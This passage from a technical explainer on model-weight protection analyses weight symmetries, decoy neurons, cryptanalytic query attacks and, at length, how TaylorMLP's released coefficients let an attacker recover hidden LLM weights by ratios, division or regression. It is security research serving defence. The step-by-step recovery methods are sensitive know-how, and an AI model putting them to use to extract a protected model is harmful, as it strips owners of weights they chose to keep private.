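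The three matrices of one such block in Llama-3-8B hold about 176 million weights. To disguise them, the owner has 14,336 secret factors and a secret order for the 14,336 units. A dense 14,336 × 14,336 mixing matrix would have about 206 million secret entries. The rescaling also leaves V unchanged, so the release contains all of its nearly 59 million entries at their original values, with only the columns reordered.

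### Where dense mixing does work

A transformer also has places where one matrix follows another with no activation in between. An attention head multiplies each token's vector by a value matrix W_V, takes a weighted average of the results across tokens, and multiplies that average by an output matrix W_O. The averaging uses the same weights for every coordinate, so mixing the coordinates before it gives the same result as mixing them after. The owner can therefore release W_V·M and M⁻¹·W_O, for any invertible matrix M, without changing the head's output.

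For example, suppose the averaged values are (3, 1) and a column of W_O is (2, 4), so the output is 3·2 + 1·4 = 10. The owner can replace the second value with the sum of both, giving (3, 4), and change the column to (−2, 4). The output is still 3·(−2) + 4·4 = 10. ReLU prevents this kind of sum in the MLP block.

The head's query and key matrices, which determine the weights of the average, allow less mixing in many recent models. These models mark each token's position by rotating pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys, and any change must be compatible with those rotations. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which uses such symmetries to make models easier to quantize, finds that this limits rotations to one free angle per pair. It also contrasts attention with the MLP, where an owner can rotate the hidden list just before W and rotate W to match, but cannot fold that rotation into V because the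 activation comes between them. A standalone release would have to include the rotation as a separate step, where the user could read it.

The owner can hide more in the residual stream, the list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3-8B) that every layer reads from and adds its output to. Before a layer reads the list, an operation called RMSNorm divides it by its root mean square and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. If the owner moves those gains into the matrices that follow, rotating the list before RMSNorm gives the same result as rotating it afterward, because a rotation doesn't change the root mean square. *ARO* (2026) shows that the owner can then rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream in a coordinated way and keep the model's function exactly the same. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that if the gains stay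 in RMSNorm, the owner can still reorder the entries and flip their signs, provided the gains change to match.

A secret rotation R turns V into RᵀV, which changes nearly every entry but preserves the columns' lengths and the angles between them. The matrix of inner products between columns, VᵀV, does not change, so two units whose incoming weights were 53 degrees apart remain 53 degrees apart. The owner also has to use the same rotation throughout the model, so an attacker who estimates it in one place, perhaps with the help of a public base model, can undo it everywhere.

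| Place | What the owner can change without changing the output | What stays readable |
|---|---|---|
| MLP with ReLU | order of units, positive scale of each unit | directions, angles, each unit's overall effect |
| MLP with GELU or SiLU, ungated | order of units | every weight, in a different order |
| MLP with tanh | order and sign of units | every weight, up to sign |
| Gated MLP with SiLU | order of units, scale of U against W | every entry of V, directions in U |
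| Value and output matrices of a head | any invertible mixing | the product W_V·W_O |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | one rotation for the whole model | lengths and angles, products of matrices |

Dense mixing in an attention head prevents exact recovery of the original W_V and W_O. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) points out that the head's output determines only their product, so the original pair can't be distinguished from countless others. This does little to protect the owner, because the thief still has the product and therefore a head that gives the same answers at full speed.

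The thief can fine-tune the copy too. An owner could try to make this harder by scaling the matrices very unevenly. *Same Function, Different Gradients* shows that scaling a query matrix up and its key matrix down, or the reverse, makes one matrix's gradient (the signal that guides training) larger and the other's smaller. But a thief could even out the scales before training, or multiply W_V by W_O and split the product into two new matrices of similar scale.

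### Could unrelated weights do the same job?

The theorem of Godfrey and colleagues covers linear changes that work whatever the surrounding weights are. An owner might still hope that, for one particular network, a completely different set of weights computes the same function. Mathematicians call a network identifiable if the only other weights that compute its function come from the reorderings and rescalings (or sign flips) already described.

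Sussmann proved in 1992 that tanh networks with one hidden layer are identifiable as long as no smaller network computes the same function. Fefferman extended this to tanh networks with any number of layers in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994). Fefferman and Markel list his conditions in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*. All weights and biases must be non-zero, no two biases in a layer may have the same absolute value, and the ratio between two weights leaving the same unit must not be a simple fraction, where the layer's width determines which fractions count as simple. Under these conditions, the outputs for all possible inputs together determine the number of layers, their widths and all the weights, up to the order and signs of the hidden units.

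The proof feeds complex numbers into the network. Tanh becomes infinite at evenly spaced points in the complex plane. For a first-layer unit tanh(wt + θ), the spacing of these points gives w up to sign, and their position then gives θ. The second layer's infinities cluster around the first layer's, the third layer's cluster around the second's, and so on, so the number of levels of clustering gives the network's depth. The proof assumes that the output is known exactly and that the weights are real-valued. Weights stored in 16 bits would often break the condition on ratios, because the ratio of two such numbers is often a simple fraction.

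ReLU networks reveal their weights differently, because each unit puts a kink in the output where it switches on or off. The kinks of first-layer units lie along straight lines (or flat surfaces when there are more inputs), while those of deeper units can bend where they cross earlier ones. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, used this geometry to separate the layers. For every architecture with a single output and layers that never get wider and have at least two units each, they constructed a network whose function determines its weights up to order and positive scaling, if degenerate networks are excluded as alternatives. The theorem guarantees that such a network exists for each architecture, not that every trained network is identifiable. It also doesn't cover a transformer's MLP block, which gets wider in the middle.

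Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, removed the restriction on widening. They proved that any ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in every hidden layer has a region of identifiable weights with non-zero volume. But they also constructed regions where the weights can vary continuously without changing the function, even though no unit is superfluous, so some ReLU networks do have twins. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments by Grigsby and colleagues in which this freedom became rarer as networks got wider and more common as they got deeper.

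If a network is identifiable, its function determines its weights up to order and scale (or sign). A release that preserves the function exactly can therefore only make the weights hard to compute. For these networks, this makes precise the limit on obfuscation that Huang and colleagues suspected. However, none of these theorems covers a full transformer with gated SiLU blocks, and Grillo and Montúfar say the classification of transformer symmetries has only started.

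### Decoy neurons

The ReLU theorems compare networks of the same shape, and the one-layer tanh theorem assumes that no unit is superfluous. An owner can get around both by adding units. Fefferman and Markel mention the basic trick as a counterexample that their conditions have to exclude. If two units have the same incoming weights and bias, the output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights. In the ReLU example, the owner could replace 2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1) with

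7·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1) − 0.5·ReLU(30x₁ + 40x₂ − 10)

The function is the same, but the release now contains an extra unit and misleading outgoing weights. Both units have the direction (0.6, 0.8) and switch on along the same line. An attacker who divides each unit's incoming weights and bias by the length of its incoming weight vector will spot the match, rescale the outgoing weights to 7 and −5, and add them to get 2.

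For tanh networks with one hidden layer, Sussmann's work implies that all exact decoys are about this easy to find. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) builds on that work. A network has a removable unit only if some unit has zero outgoing weights, has zero incoming weights (so its output is constant), or has the same incoming weights and bias as another unit, possibly with all the signs flipped. Otherwise, the tanh units cannot cancel out, whatever outgoing weights the owner chooses. An attacker can check for these cases, merge or delete those units, and repeat until none are left.

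ReLU decoys are nearly as easy to spot. A decoy with a non-zero outgoing weight puts a kink in the output, which only a unit with a kink in exactly the same place can cancel. The two units' incoming weights must therefore point in the same or opposite directions. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof by Petzka and colleagues that ReLU networks with one hidden layer have no further symmetries unless two units share a kink in this way. The owner could also add a unit whose bias keeps it switched off for every realistic input, and give it any outgoing weights. An attacker can find likely decoys of this kind by running ordinary data through the model and noting which units never switch on.

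Some decoys might survive these tests. Deep ReLU networks can contain the subtler redundancy that Grillo and Montúfar constructed, though none of the schemes described earlier uses it. An owner who tolerates small errors could also add near-duplicates, which would force the attacker to decide how nearly parallel two neurons must be to count as duplicates. However, every decoy adds computation for the legitimate user, and a thief who fails to remove the decoys still has a working model. Decoys make more sense with a TEE, as in ConvShatter, because the TEE can secretly discard a decoy's output, so the released weights don't have to cancel it.

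### Reading weights from queries alone

The kinks of a ReLU network also allow an attacker to recover weights without seeing any of them. Suppose the attacker can only submit inputs to the two-unit block and read the outputs. They hold x₁ at 0 and increase x₂ from −1. The output stays at 10 until x₂ reaches 0.25, then rises by 8 per unit of x₂. A small increase in x₁ raises the output at a rate of 5 just below this kink and 11 just above it. The slope therefore jumps by 6 along x₁ and by 8 along x₂. The jump (6, 8) is the hidden unit's incoming weights (3, 4) multiplied by its outgoing weight 2, so it gives the attacker the direction of the incoming weights. The position of the kink gives the unit's bias on the same scale.

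The jump leaves the overall sign of the incoming weights and bias ambiguous, because a unit with incoming weights (−3, −4), bias 1 and the same outgoing weight would produce the same jump. Attackers have to work out this sign separately, which has been one of the harder steps in deep networks.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov developed this kind of attack in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), treating the network like a cipher whose secret key is its weights. The attacker works through the network layer by layer, searching along a line through the input space, narrowing the interval that contains a kink, and measuring the slopes on both sides. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) explains that in deeper layers, some units in the previous layer may be switched off near a kink, and the kink then doesn't reveal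 the weights that connect to them. The attacker has to find other kinks of the same neuron and combine the partial results. TraintoDefend, the defence that the paper attacks, interferes with this by changing how similar the neurons' weights are.

*Span Recovery for Deep Neural Networks with Applications to Input Obfuscation* (Jayaram, Woodruff and Zhang, 2020) aimed for less but also covered smooth activations. The slopes of the output at any input are a combination of the first-layer units' incoming weights, so collecting slopes at many random inputs reveals the span of those weights (the set of all their combinations). The paper proves that for ReLU networks, an attacker can recover at least half of the span's dimensions under mild assumptions. For smooth activations, the attacker can recover approximately the whole span, even when the network outputs only 0 or 1. These results concern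 first layers with fewer units than inputs. A Llama-3-8B block has 14,336 units and 4,096 inputs, so the span would normally be the whole space and the attacker would learn nothing from recovering it.

Later attacks need less information, but the networks they target are still very small. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the predicted class. It succeeded on networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 units each, trained on small images of handwritten digits or clothing. It recovered every neuron except those that never or almost never switch on, and the copies agreed with the originals on over 98 percent of 100,000 random-noise inputs. That figure doesn't directly measure agreement on real images.

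*Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) tries to build complete networks from partly recovered weight directions. Several of its stages use gradients, hidden activations or the true weights of earlier layers, so it calls its results assisted extraction.

Limited precision also hinders the attacker, who measures a jump in slope by subtracting nearly equal outputs, because rounding errors can easily exceed the difference. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), which instead tries to extract weights by measuring a chip's power consumption, notes that the polynomial-time query attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and that they target relatively small or simple ReLU networks whose layers get narrower. It judges them inapplicable to its own larger image models, which have layers that widen and use 16-bit numbers. LLMs usually run at 16 bits or fewer and have blocks that widen, and those with GELU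 or SiLU have no kinks to search for.

Unlike an API customer, an attacker with a standalone release can feed chosen inputs to a single block instead of the whole network, read the block's inputs and outputs directly, and compute with the released numbers in 64-bit arithmetic. The attacker therefore already has some of the help that *Extraction meets Distillation* had to assume. How much easier this makes recovery depends on what the owner published in place of the missing weights.

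## Releasing Taylor coefficients instead of weights, and how the weights were recovered

TaylorMLP replaces each weight in the second matrix of an MLP block with several published numbers. Wang and colleagues presented the scheme at the EMNLP conference in November 2024 and said the replacement was irreversible. Seven months later, Yang and colleagues posted an attack that reversed it on a desktop processor.

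### From one weight to several coefficients

A Taylor series is most accurate near one chosen point. Its constant term is the function's value at that point, the next coefficient is the slope there, and the one after that is half the rate at which the slope changes. In general, the coefficient of order n is the n-th derivative at that point divided by n! (1 × 2 × … × n).

Wang and colleagues expand the activation separately for each hidden unit. The owner runs a large sample of text through the model and records the smallest and largest values of z, the unit's input from the first matrix, V, before the bias b is added. The midpoint of these two values is the unit's centre, z₀. The expansion point, p, is the activation's input when z is at the centre, so p = z₀ + b. For example, if z ranges from −1.4 to 2.0 and b is 0.2, then z₀ is 0.3 and p is 0.5.

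The owner then multiplies the outgoing weights into the coefficients. If W(i) is the list of weights leading to output i, the coefficients of order n are

Θ(i,n) = W(i) ⊙ Act⁽ⁿ⁾(z₀ + b) / n!

where Act⁽ⁿ⁾ is the n-th derivative of the activation. Order 0 also contains the output bias c. The user's machine computes z from V in the normal way and then adds up

y(i) = ⟨Θ(i,0), 1⟩ + ⟨Θ(i,1), z − z₀⟩ + … + ⟨Θ(i,N), (z − z₀)ᴺ⟩

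The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and summing the results, and the powers apply to each entry separately. N is the order of the release, so each hidden weight becomes N + 1 published numbers.

Suppose the unit above uses SiLU and has an outgoing weight of 0.04 to some output. Leaving c aside, an order-4 release contains these numbers in place of the 0.04:

| Order | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
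|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.012449 | 0.029598 | 0.008825 | −0.001472 | −0.000555 |

When z is 1.3, it is 1 above the centre, so every power of that distance equals 1 and the user's machine adds the five coefficients to get 0.0488. The original block would compute 0.04·SiLU(1.5) = 0.0491.

The release includes V and z₀ unaltered because the user needs both to compute z − z₀. The attention layers are also unaltered. The formulas cover only the plain MLP block, but Llama and Mistral use gated MLP blocks. Presumably, the release for those models also includes U, and the user multiplies each unit's polynomial by its entry of xU.

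TaylorMLP doesn't hide all of W either. In Llama-3-8B, Wang and colleagues protected the outgoing weights of 10,000 of the 14,336 hidden units in each layer. That comes to 1.31 billion protected weights, about 16 percent of the model. They protected 8,000 of 14,336 units per layer in Mistral-7B and 2,560 of 10,240 in Phi-2. They chose the units whose z varied least, and protected as many as they could while keeping the model's accuracy.

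Units with a wide range are worth avoiding because their series may not converge across that range. As the number of terms grows, the series converges to the activation for every z with GELU but not with SiLU, although Wang and colleagues state that it always does. The logistic function inside SiLU becomes infinite at some complex numbers, as tanh does, and the closest of these to the centre p are ±πi. The series therefore converges only when z is within √(p² + π²) of p, which is 3.18 for the unit in the example. If z is 4 above p, the five coefficients give 0.036 instead of 0.178, and adding many more terms makes the error grow without limit.

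### Accuracy and delay

The order of the released Taylor series determines the model's accuracy and speed. Wang and colleagues measured the following for Llama-3-8B, with accuracy averaged over four question-answering tests.

| Order N | Seconds per token | Slowdown | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.031 | – | 0.440 |
| 0 | 0.036 | 1.16× | 0.207 |
| 2 | 0.068 | 2.19× | 0.434 |
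| 4 | 0.134 | 4.32× | 0.440 |
| 6 | 0.228 | 7.35× | 0.441 |
| 8 | 0.324 | 10.45× | 0.441 |

An order-0 release treats each protected unit's activation as a constant, which ruins the model. Order 4 is enough for Llama-3-8B to match the original. At order 8, Mistral-7B and Phi-2 come within 0.002 of their original averages but run 8.73 and 3.87 times slower, respectively.

Wang and colleagues also slightly overstate the similarity when they say that the generated tokens precisely match those of the original model. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, the word overlap between the order-8 release and the original reached about 0.9, where 1 is complete overlap. In one of their examples, about an auction of Michael Jackson's belongings, the order-8 answer gives the same main facts in slightly different words.

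The delay is less secure than it looks in the table, because a user can drop the higher-order terms. The coefficients of orders 0 to 4 are the same whether the owner publishes up to order 4 or up to order 8. Someone with the order-8 release of Llama-3-8B can therefore delete the last four orders and generate a token in 0.134 seconds instead of 0.324, with almost no change in accuracy. Keeping only orders 0 to 2 cuts the time to 0.068 seconds and lowers average accuracy by 0.006.

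The measured delay is also much longer than the extra arithmetic explains. At order 8, the release adds about 10.5 billion numbers to a model that already uses about 7.5 billion weights for each token. By that rough count, each token should take about 2.4 times as long, but the measured figure was 10.45 times. The rest of the delay presumably comes from how the test program did the calculation, so better code would recover some of the speed.

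### Tests with an attacker who retrains

Wang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could rebuild the protected weights by training. They replaced those weights with random numbers, kept everything else at its original values, and trained the model in two ways.

In the fine-tuning test, Mistral-7B and Phi-2 were trained on the four question-answering datasets. Average accuracy after training was 0.078 for Mistral-7B and 0.098 for Phi-2, compared with 0.460 and 0.386 for the order-8 releases. The retrained models' scores are low enough to raise doubts about the test. MMLU and OpenbookQA questions have four options, so guessing should score about 0.25, but the retrained Mistral-7B scored 0.12 on MMLU and 0.02 on OpenbookQA. The models had probably stopped producing usable answers.

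In the distillation test, they trained a Llama-3-8B with random protected weights to imitate the original model's outputs, then measured its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a score for how badly a model predicts text. The original scored 12.72, the order-8 release 12.75 and the distilled model about 257 (the paper gives both 256.62 and 265.62). Given a passage about a Chinese poet, the distilled model repeated "addCriterion" over and over.

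The training settings made this failure almost certain. The distillation used 35,600 texts once, in batches of 64, for about 560 updates, with a learning rate that started at 0.00001 and fell steadily. AdamW, the training method, moves a weight by no more than roughly the learning rate in each update, so a weight could move by at most about 0.003 over the whole run. Weights in such a model are typically of the order of 0.01, so most of the random numbers must have stayed close to where they started. An attacker with more data and a higher learning rate would probably do better, though possibly still not well enough to be useful.

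Both tests also simulated an attacker who ignored the released coefficients and tried to learn W from scratch, although the coefficients were calculated directly from W. The tests therefore didn't measure whether an attacker could recover W from the coefficients algebraically. Wang and colleagues wrote that this is theoretically infeasible, but they didn't try it or prove that nobody could do it.

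Their claim that the release blocks LoRA fine-tuning was also untested, and is doubtful even without an attack on the coefficients. LoRA freezes the existing weights and trains small matrices alongside them. People often attach these to the attention matrices, which TaylorMLP publishes unchanged, and gradients can pass through a polynomial as easily as through an activation.

### The same factor for every output

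Each coefficient is an original weight multiplied by Act⁽ⁿ⁾(p)/n!. This factor depends on the hidden unit and the order, but not on the output, so within each order TaylorMLP only multiplies all of a unit's outgoing weights by the same number. This rescaling leaves the direction of those weights readable, and TaylorMLP applies it N + 1 times with different factors.

For example, suppose the unit also has an outgoing weight of −0.06 to another output. Its order-1 and order-2 coefficients for that output are −0.044398 and −0.013237. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.298, the same ratio as for the 0.04 weight. In Llama-3-8B, a unit's ratio would be the same for all 4,096 outputs.

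This is enough to remove the delay without finding a single original weight. For each hidden unit, the user divides the coefficients of every order by the order-1 coefficient. With t = z − z₀, the example unit gives

0.421 + t + 0.298t² − 0.0497t³ − 0.0188t⁴

The user evaluates this polynomial once per hidden unit and multiplies the results by the matrix of order-1 coefficients. When t is 1, the polynomial gives 1.650. Multiplying by 0.029598 gives 0.0488 for the first output, as before, and multiplying by −0.044398 gives −0.0733 for the other.

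The block then needs one matrix multiplication, like the original, instead of the nine that the order-8 release needed. The 14,336 short polynomials add very little work to a multiplication by 59 million weights. (If the block has an output bias, the user adds up the order-0 coefficients separately, which gives one constant per output.) The user can also fine-tune the matrix of order-1 coefficients, because it is an ordinary weight matrix.

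Neither Wang and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues discuss this shortcut, but it follows from the formula for Θ. It removes the delay and the resistance to fine-tuning, the two promised features that mattered most commercially, and leaves only the exact values of W hidden.

### Dividing one order by another

To find those values, the attacker needs p. Yang and colleagues get it by dividing one order's coefficient by another's. Both coefficients contain the same weight, so it cancels. For orders 1 and 2, the factorials leave a 2 in the denominator:

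Θ₁ / (2Θ₂) = Act′(p) / Act″(p)

The left side is published, and the only unknown on the right is p. Because the activation is elementwise, each hidden unit has its own equation, which the attacker can solve separately with a standard numerical method such as Newton's. They then divide Θ₁ by Act′(p) to get the weight, and subtract the published z₀ from p to get the bias b.

In the example, the attacker sees Θ₁ = 0.029598 and Θ₂ = 0.008825, and calculates a ratio of 1.677. For SiLU, the two derivatives are

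Act′(p) = σ + pσ(1 − σ)

Act″(p) = σ(1 − σ)·(2 + p(1 − 2σ))

where σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵖ). At p = 0.5 they equal 0.7400 and 0.4412, and dividing the first by the second gives 1.677. The weight is therefore 0.029598 / 0.7400 = 0.0400.

The equation also has a solution at about p = −3.84, where both derivatives are negative and their ratio is again 1.677. Yang and colleagues expect the ratio to be invertible for most pairs of orders, but it isn't for SiLU with orders 1 and 2. Every expansion point between 0 and about 2.4 has the same ratio as a point below −2.4.

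The order-3 coefficient shows which solution is right. At p = −3.84, Act′(p) is −0.0579, so the weight would have to be −0.511, which would give an order-3 coefficient of about +0.00087. The published coefficient is −0.001472, which matches p = 0.5 and a weight of 0.04. An attacker without order 3 could still make a good guess, since z₀ is 0.3 and the false solution would require a bias of −4.14.

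An attacker does better to leave order 0 out of the ratios when the model has an output bias, c. Yang and colleagues allow any pair of orders from 0 upwards, and their general equation omits c, although the release algorithm includes it. Suppose c adds 0.01 to the example's order-0 coefficient, making it 0.022449. An attacker who divides this by Θ₁ and ignores c gets p = 0.96 and a weight of 0.032, which is 19 percent too low. Ratios of orders 1 and above avoid this error because c doesn't affect those coefficients. Once the attacker knows the weight and p, they can subtract 0.04·SiLU(0.5) from the order-0 coefficient to recover c = 0.01.

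### How much of W came back

Yang and colleagues converted the second MLP matrix in every layer of six models and ran the attack on the results. They used a computer with 20 processor cores and no GPU, and counted a weight as recovered if it was within 1 percent of the original. The column on failed hidden units is the number of missed weights divided by the number of outgoing weights per unit.

| Model | Weights attacked | Recovered | Weights missed | Hidden units failed | Time |
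|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 28 million | 99.99% | 768 | 1 | 20 s |
| OPT-1.3B | 403 million | 99.76% | 1,003,519 | 490 | 117 s |
| OPT-2.7B | 839 million | 99.82% | 1,512,960 | 591 | 188 s |
| OPT-6.7B | 2.15 billion | 99.88% | 2,568,189 | 627 | 418 s |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.44 billion | 100% | 0 | 0 | 319 s |
| Llama-2-13B | 2.83 billion | 100% | 0 | 0 | 571 s |

The most expensive attack would have cost $0.22 on a comparable rented machine.

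When the attack fails, it fails on whole hidden units. A unit in OPT-125M has 768 outgoing weights, exactly the number the attack missed. In each of the three larger OPT models, the number of missed weights is within three of a multiple of the number per unit. This makes sense because all of a unit's weights depend on the same expansion point. Yang and colleagues' map of the errors in OPT-1.3B likewise shows a few bad channels and very small errors elsewhere.

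They attribute the failures to rounding, which they reduced by switching from 16-bit to 64-bit arithmetic. The ratios of SiLU and GELU derivatives are stable near zero but unstable further away. At p = 0.5, a 0.1 percent error in the ratio changes the recovered weight by about 0.05 percent. At p = −12, the ratio hardly changes with p, so the same error shifts the solution by 0.11 and makes the weight about 9 percent too small.

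An unstable ratio shouldn't matter when p is large and positive, because SiLU is almost a straight line with slope 1 there. When p is above about 6.5, Θ₁ is within 1 percent of the weight, so the attacker can use Θ₁ as an estimate of it.

Yang and colleagues say they followed the original evaluation in choosing OPT and Llama, but Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-2. The Llama-2 results still apply well to Llama-3 and Mistral, which have the same kind of gated SiLU block. The OPT results are harder to interpret because the public OPT models use ReLU, whereas Yang and colleagues mention only SiLU and GELU and don't say which activation they used for OPT.

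The activation function was probably not ReLU. A ReLU unit with a positive expansion point has Θ₁ equal to the weight, and all its higher orders are zero. If the expansion point is negative, every order is zero apart from any output bias, so nobody could recover the unit's weights from the release. An attack would fail on every such unit, which is hard to reconcile with a recovery rate above 99.7 percent. The release also wouldn't work as a model, because each protected unit would be always on or always off.

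Yang and colleagues most likely applied the derivatives of a smooth activation to OPT's weights. If so, the OPT rows show that the algebra and the numerical solver work on those weights, but not that the attack broke a usable release of OPT. The Llama rows are better evidence that the attack works on a usable release.

### Llama needs only one division

The ratio attack does more work than necessary on Llama. Llama's MLP blocks have no biases, and neither do Mistral's. With b = 0, the expansion point is simply z₀, which the owner publishes. The attacker can calculate Act′(z₀) directly and divide:

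W(i) = Θ(i,1) / Act′(z₀)

If z₀ is 0.5, SiLU's slope there is 0.7400, so a Θ₁ of 0.029598 gives a weight of 0.029598 / 0.7400 = 0.0400. The attacker doesn't have to solve an equation or rule out a false solution. SiLU's slope is zero near −1.28, so for a unit with z₀ near that point the attacker would use the second-order coefficient. Units with z₀ far below zero are less of a problem than in the ratio attack, because the attacker doesn't have to estimate p.

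z₀ is the midpoint of a measured range, and the release algorithm lists it among its outputs, although Yang and colleagues describe it as a source of randomness and present p as an unknown to solve for. For two of the three models that Wang and colleagues tested, TaylorMLP therefore hides W behind a factor that anyone can calculate from the release. The third, Phi-2, does have biases, so an attacker would need the ratio.

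An owner might try to repair this by disguising z₀. The release computes a polynomial instead of SiLU, so the owner can rescale z, which SiLU doesn't allow. They could multiply a unit's column of V and its z₀ by a secret number α, and divide its order-n coefficients by αⁿ. The output would stay the same, but a single division would no longer give the weight.

The attacker needs only three orders to get around this. The numerator and denominator of Θ₁Θ₃/Θ₂² both contain the weight squared and α⁴, which cancel. In the example, the ratio is −0.56 whether α is 1 or 2. The attacker again has one equation for p and can use order 4 to check the solution.

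### Recovering W by linear regression

An attacker could also ignore the coefficients and treat the released second layer as a black box. In a block without biases, they can calculate every hidden unit's value for any input, since V and U are public, and they can read the block's output. Each output is a sum of known hidden values multiplied by unknown weights, so the attacker could estimate the weights with ordinary linear regression.

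With two hidden units, two inputs are enough. Suppose the hidden values (1, 2) give an output of −0.02 and the hidden values (3, 1) give 0.09. The weights then satisfy

w₁ + 2w₂ = −0.02

3w₁ + w₂ = 0.09

and the solution is w₁ = 0.04 and w₂ = −0.03. For a layer of Llama-3-8B, the attacker subtracts the contributions of the unprotected units and solves for the other 10,000. This takes at least 10,000 tokens with sufficiently varied hidden values. The 4,096 outputs share the same hidden values, so the attacker can do the most expensive step once and reuse it, and each layer takes less than a trillion multiplications. An ordinary computer can do that in seconds or minutes.

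The released layer only approximates the activation, so its outputs contain small errors that would carry over into the estimated weights. The attacker can avoid most of this error by computing the hidden values with the same truncated Taylor polynomial that the release uses. They know its coefficients because p equals z₀. If the block has biases, they have to find those first, for example with the ratio attack.

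Neither team tried regression, so there are no measured results. Regression differs from Wang and colleagues' distillation test in two ways that help the attacker. Distillation adjusted billions of weights across many layers at once to match the model's final output, whereas regression fits one layer at a time to that layer's own output. Regression also has a single best answer that standard methods calculate directly, so the attacker's starting point doesn't matter.

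Regression would recover the weights from any standalone release that hides only a linear layer and lets the user see its inputs and outputs, whatever numbers the owner publishes in place of the weights. Hiding the first matrix too would make recovery much harder, but smooth activations no longer rule it out. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) extends query-based weight recovery from ReLU to GELU, SiLU and several other activations, and reports recovering both weights and biases from black-box queries.

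## When extra released parameters help the attacker

In an order-8 TaylorMLP release, the owner publishes nine numbers for every weight they hide. Yang and colleagues attribute the scheme's weakness to its mostly elementwise transformations combined with these added parameters, which together let an attacker write down equations for the original weights and solve them. Counting these equations shows how much each extra order reveals about the original weights.

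### Equations and unknowns

If we ignore the output bias, a hidden unit with D outgoing weights has D + 1 unknowns, namely the D weights and the unit's expansion point p. A release of order N contains N + 1 coefficients for each weight, so the attacker sees D(N + 1) numbers that all depend on only these D + 1 unknowns.

At order 0 the attacker has D equations for D + 1 unknowns, one too few. Each higher order adds D equations and no new unknowns, because the activation is public and p determines all its derivatives, so the total is already 2D at order 1. In Llama-3-8B, where D is 4,096, an order-8 release contains 36,864 numbers per protected unit for at most 4,097 unknowns. Neither team gives this count, but it follows from the formula for the coefficients.

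Here are the coefficients for a SiLU unit with p = 0.5 and three outgoing weights, each multiplied by n! to remove the factorial:

| Secret weight | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0124 | 0.0296 | 0.0176 | −0.0088 | −0.0133 |
| −0.06 | −0.0187 | −0.0444 | −0.0265 | 0.0133 | 0.0200 |
| 0.10 | 0.0311 | 0.0740 | 0.0441 | −0.0221 | −0.0333 |

Apart from rounding, every row is a multiple of every other row, so the table has rank one. Each entry is the weight for its row times the derivative for its column. One full row and one full column, which together contain 4,104 of the 36,864 numbers for a Llama-3-8B unit, are enough to calculate the rest.

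Across the whole model, Wang and colleagues turn 1.31 billion protected weights into about 11.8 billion published numbers. At 16 bits each, that is an increase from 2.6 GB to 23.6 GB. Anyone could shrink the release back to about 1.31 billion numbers by keeping one order and storing eight ratios per unit in place of the other orders.

The extra numbers make the released model more accurate. But at order 2, which brings Llama-3-8B close to its original scores, an attacker has three times as many equations as unknowns. Because Llama's expansion points are public, even a useless order-0 release is normally enough to recover W.

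Publishing a second version of the same model helps the attacker further. Yang and colleagues suggest a stronger version of their weight-recovery game, in which the attacker can obtain several releases of the same model. If an owner recalibrates TaylorMLP on different text and publishes the result, each unit's centre moves, but both centres are public, so the attacker gets D(N + 1) more equations and no new unknowns. Two order-0 releases would usually be enough to find a secret bias.

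The attacker can use surplus equations to reduce rounding errors. In exact arithmetic, all 4,096 outputs give the same ratio between two orders. If the owner rounds each coefficient separately, the ratios differ slightly, and averaging 4,096 independent errors makes the typical error about 64 times smaller.

Some of the added equations help little because the ratios between derivatives become unstable away from zero, but the attacker can ignore those ratios. An order-8 release contains the order-2 release in readable form, so any attack on order 2 also works on order 8.

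### Where counting goes wrong

Comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns is a useful guide, but it doesn't by itself prove a scheme secure or insecure. Extra equations may add no information, like those from ReLU's higher-order coefficients, which are always zero.

A system with too few equations can still leak information about the weights. If p is secret, an order-0 release reveals the ratios between all of a unit's outgoing weights, but not their overall size. Partial information can also be enough for an attack. Jayaram and colleagues recovered the span of a network's first-layer weights from queries and used it to find directions in which the input can change without affecting the first layer's output. Without needing to know any individual weight, they added large amounts of noise along those directions, and the network confidently classified the resulting images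 as digits.

A system can have enough equations to determine its unknowns and still be too hard to solve. For example, the product of two primes determines both primes. A short search factors 8,633 into 89 and 97, but nobody knows an efficient way to factor the product on an ordinary computer when the primes have hundreds of digits. TaylorMLP's equations are easy to solve because they separate by hidden unit. The attacker solves 10,000 small problems per layer, each with one unknown expansion point, instead of solving for all the points at once.

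Within those limits, the count suggests that added parameters protect the weights only if they bring fresh secret randomness that the other released numbers don't reveal. The amount of randomness matters too. If the owner gives each hidden unit its own secret activation, each order adds one unknown per unit, the derivative, but still adds D equations. The attacker can no longer calculate the exact weights, but can still recover their ratios and the shape of the unit's polynomial, which is enough to run the model at full speed.

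The owner could instead add a separate random error to every coefficient, which adds an unknown for every equation. But nothing in the release cancels these errors, so they have to be small enough not to spoil the model's answers. The published coefficients therefore stay close to the true ones, and an attacker can reduce the errors further by fitting a rank-one table to the published coefficients. Decoy neurons can have large random weights, but the release has to include units that cancel their effect, and an attacker can identify the decoys from those units.

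### Multiplying the polynomial out

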